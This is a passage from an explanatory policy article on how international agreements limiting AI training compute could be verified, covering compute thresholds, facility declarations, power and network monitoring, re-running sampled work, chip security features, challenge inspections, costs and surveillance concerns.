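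The draft also has a threshold for hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach the upper limit in

10^24 ÷ (16 × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 s,

or two years. They would reach the lower limit in about a week, so an unregistered cluster could break the approval rule fairly easily but would need a lot of patience to break the ban.

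### Why the thresholds have to fall

If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only 10^24 after

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss more and more capable models, although the biggest companies would probably stay above it because their training runs keep growing.

To prevent the same abilities, the hardware threshold would have to fall just as quickly, from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year and less than 2 after two years. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to be a concern. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their agreement would also ban research into more efficient training. Even a short lapse in this ban could seriously weaken the limit. One invention, the transformer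 design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Lower thresholds also mean more places to watch. If the world has 50 million H100e, the 1% that Rodriguez and Cox place outside large data centres is 500,000. Those could form at most 50 clusters of 10,000 H100e, 500 of 1,000, or about 31,000 of 16. The real numbers would be lower, because many of these chips are in still smaller groups.

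Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared sites to cope with a lower threshold much better than the search for hidden sites, which gets harder as sites shrink. Inspectors at a declared site already watch every chip, so lowering the threshold doesn't change their methods, though it adds to the cost of enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that no agreement could permanently block access to a fixed level of AI ability. It recommends that verification cover the most advanced models of the day and give governments time to prepare defences before similar models become cheap.

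Governments could instead limit what a model can do, however much computation went into it. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In late 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI revived the idea by proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

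A capability limit based on perplexity would also be hard to verify. An inspector would have to know that the company had tested its best model and had not trained it to score badly. That would require knowing what the company's chips had been doing, so a capability limit would need much the same monitoring as a compute threshold. The limit would not help inspectors find a model in an undeclared data centre.

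### Declaration and inventory

Under the Scher agreement, each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction, which would stop a country from writing off good chips as scrap.

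Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras to check that they stayed in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It also inspects facilities during construction to check that they match their declared designs. Doing the same at data centres could reveal a hidden room for undeclared chips inside a declared site, where the extra power and cooling would attract little attention.

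Scher and Thiergart think most technical verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often take their place. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, while only three include re-running a sample of the declared work. Inspectors can count machines and confirm that they are switched off. Finding out what a running machine is computing is much harder, and most current research is about that.

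### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the possible methods into six layers. Each layer is meant to handle all four checks, so if one layer fails, the others can still catch a violation.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Basic versions on sale; none secure enough for rival states | The operator's own chips provide the evidence |
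| Network taps | Devices record data passing between machines | Designs that use existing parts | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use with declared work | Laboratory tests | Limited precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Common in other fields | Few people may know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Common in other fields | Staff may lie |
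| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | In use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people are ready sooner because they need no new technology. They also make the technical layers harder to defeat, since tampering with a chip or a meter takes skilled staff who might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, though a secret project would try to manage with fewer.

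The layers are less independent for hidden sites than for declared ones. Taps and power meters only work where someone has installed them, so for hidden sites the technical layers depend on tracking chips from the factory onward, or on chips and servers that cannot run without a licence. Neither method covers older chips until someone finds them. If a government had set aside 10,000 ordinary H100s before an agreement began, all three technical layers could miss them for the same reason.

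### Power measurements

A chip that is training a model draws power in a different pattern from one that is answering questions or sitting idle. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a sensor outside the chip could detect the difference. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe clamped to the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200. The detector learned the patterns of idling and two stages of inference, without any examples of training, and flagged everything else as suspicious.

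The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including those in which Kimpson had disguised the training in one of five ways. On a separate day of testing, he hid short episodes of training among ordinary inference, and the monitor caught all 188 that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

Kimpson also describes two other 2026 studies, which trained detectors on examples of forbidden work. The detectors identified AI training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but did much worse against some disguises missing from their training examples, with detection falling as low as 43% in one study. Training detectors on permitted work seems more promising, since inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise.

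These are still laboratory results. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, and he did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once.

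The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out some of that work, the monitor will raise constant alarms and inspectors will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Inspectors could avoid this by making the recording on their own hardware, but the monitor would then have to work equally well on the operator's chips.

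### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Companies would not let a rival government read that data, so researchers propose giving inspectors only a hash of it, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data but changes if anyone alters it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would do this for everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the original data. Inspectors could later pick some fingerprints at random and ask the operator to put the matching data through a secure facility, which would tell them only whether the records were accurate and the work was allowed.

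Random checks work here as they do for a chip registry. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there were in total.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, though it would not directly stop the chips from doing that work. Guards would also have to make sure that no other cable or radio link left the site. The design does not address undeclared data centres.

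Taps between the chips would reveal more, because they would capture the calculations as well as the final results. But the hardware that carries this traffic is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so companies would have to redesign it.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could also prove how it had used its chips by letting inspectors repeat some of the work. During training, the operator would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors would choose an interval at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at its start, and check that the result nearly matched the operator's. The match would not be exact, since large computations rarely give identical results on different hardware, and a skilled cheat might exploit the permitted difference. Inspectors would need further tests to detect records of training that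 never took place.

Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeated the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using a small cluster guarded by both sides. Inspectors would supply and run the chips so that they could rely on the results, while the operator would control what left the building to protect its secrets. Such a cluster would be new, and the paper lists building one as an unsolved problem.

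Re-running the declared work does not show whether the chips also did other work. To check that, inspectors would use the chips' power use to estimate the total work they could have done, and compare it with the declared work. At large sites, even a small error in this comparison could hide a lot of computing. In a 90-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, an operator could hide 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP within a 5% measurement error, which is more than the Scher agreement's upper limit. At Colossus 2, 5% of three months' work would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than even California's threshold.

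Inspectors can also learn little from totals about how people use a finished model. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives the example of a government that secretly runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The number of operations might look normal, so inspectors would need evidence about individual pieces of work. Cankaya's proposed system would collect this evidence with network taps and check random samples.

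### Mechanisms inside the chip

Chips could record their own work more precisely than any outside sensor. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could make the chip sign a record of everything it ran. Nvidia's H100 has a version of Confidential Computing, a related feature that hides data from the machine's owner while an agreed program processes it. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

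*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the H100's security features the most relevant today because they are built into the AI chip itself, but judges that using them to verify work for a regulator still requires research. Past security failures in such features are a reason for caution. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a widely used Intel security module that had a high official rating, and a government could put far more effort into an attack. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features.

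Flaws in hardware usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues think two to five years of development could produce mechanisms good enough to deter a state that feared getting caught, and that putting them into chips would take more time. Until then, their proposed agreement would rely on inspectors. If the inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

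### What monitoring would cost

The available figures are rough. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A would cost less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya sets a cost target, arguing that governments and companies are unlikely to accept a system that costs more than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and that 1% would be better. For 100,000 H100s at their release price, 1% is $34 million and 10% is $340 million.

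Either amount would be small for a company that could afford the chips. Research spending has been much smaller. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for work on tamper-resistant devices that could monitor AI chips and enforce rules on them, and in 2025 they announced another $2 million to $10 million for similar mechanisms. These figures exclude the cost of finding hidden data centres, which would fall mainly on intelligence agencies and probably cannot be separated from their other spending.

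### Challenge inspections

If a country suspected an undeclared site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Under the Scher agreement, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. During that time, officials from another member country could watch the site and search any person or vehicle leaving it. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would be very hard to remove unnoticed in a day. A cluster of 16 chips fits into two servers, so the delay would matter much more for small sites.

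A country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year. If other evidence had narrowed the search to 50 buildings, one of which was a secret data centre, 20 inspections would have a 40% chance of finding it. With 500 suspected buildings, the chance would be 4%. Challenge inspections are therefore better suited to confirming good intelligence than to replacing it.

A bigger weakness in the draft is that a challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Refusing an inspection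 would be suspicious, and an agreement could treat it as a violation, but inspectors would still not know what was in the building.

Inspectors would also need an agreed way to deal with ambiguous results. A fingerprint that doesn't match could mean cheating, a software bug or a faulty memory chip. Cankaya warns that if inspectors treated every error as deliberate, false alarms would destroy the agreement, and if they accepted every excuse, nobody would fear getting caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, which can lead to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. The Scher agreement allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, so misreading a result could have very serious consequences.

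### Trade secrets and military sites

AI companies fear that inspectors would steal their models or methods. Fingerprints and jointly guarded clusters are meant to prevent this. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. He assumes that each side will distrust any chip the other has made, so the operator would receive a copy of everything the inspectors' devices sent out. The design is sound in theory, but nobody has tested it against a capable intelligence service. The Scher agreement is more intrusive, since its inspectors could examine all the code and data for a training run above 10^22 FLOP. Plan A avoids part of the problem by having companies publish their research.

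Armed forces and intelligence agencies have stronger reasons to keep inspectors out. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive facilities use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign visitors, but acknowledge that other countries might find this unfair. This arrangement would also weaken verification where cheating is most likely, because a government with a secret AI project would probably put it in a military facility.

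Arms control offers some encouragement for monitoring computing power. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors were stationed outside certain missile factories for 13 years and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles leaving the site. Inspectors could similarly count the chips entering and leaving a military data centre. Checking what leaves is less informative for AI, though, because a model, unlike a missile, can be useful without leaving the building where it was made.

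### Surveillance and concentrated power

Monitoring could also intrude on people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. The main protection is to monitor only computing power above a high threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and very few individuals own even the 16 H100s that would trigger registration under the Scher agreement. This protection weakens as thresholds fall. The proposed ban on research would be more intrusive from the start, because governments would have to keep track of the specialists able to contribute to that research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

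A government that controlled a system for switching off AI chips remotely could use it to disable a rival's economy or punish a company that had displeased it. RAND's working paper recommends requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would prevent one government from acting alone, but it would not protect a smaller country from the United States and China acting together. Under the Scher agreement, those two countries would initially control the Executive Council.

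Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, but argue that the alternative is worse. They expect that without limits, a private company would build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument will persuade readers who think that outcome is likely and close, but others will see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger. They may prefer narrower measures, such as registering large clusters and auditing the biggest developers, which would provide less assurance about a rival state but would be easier to repeal.
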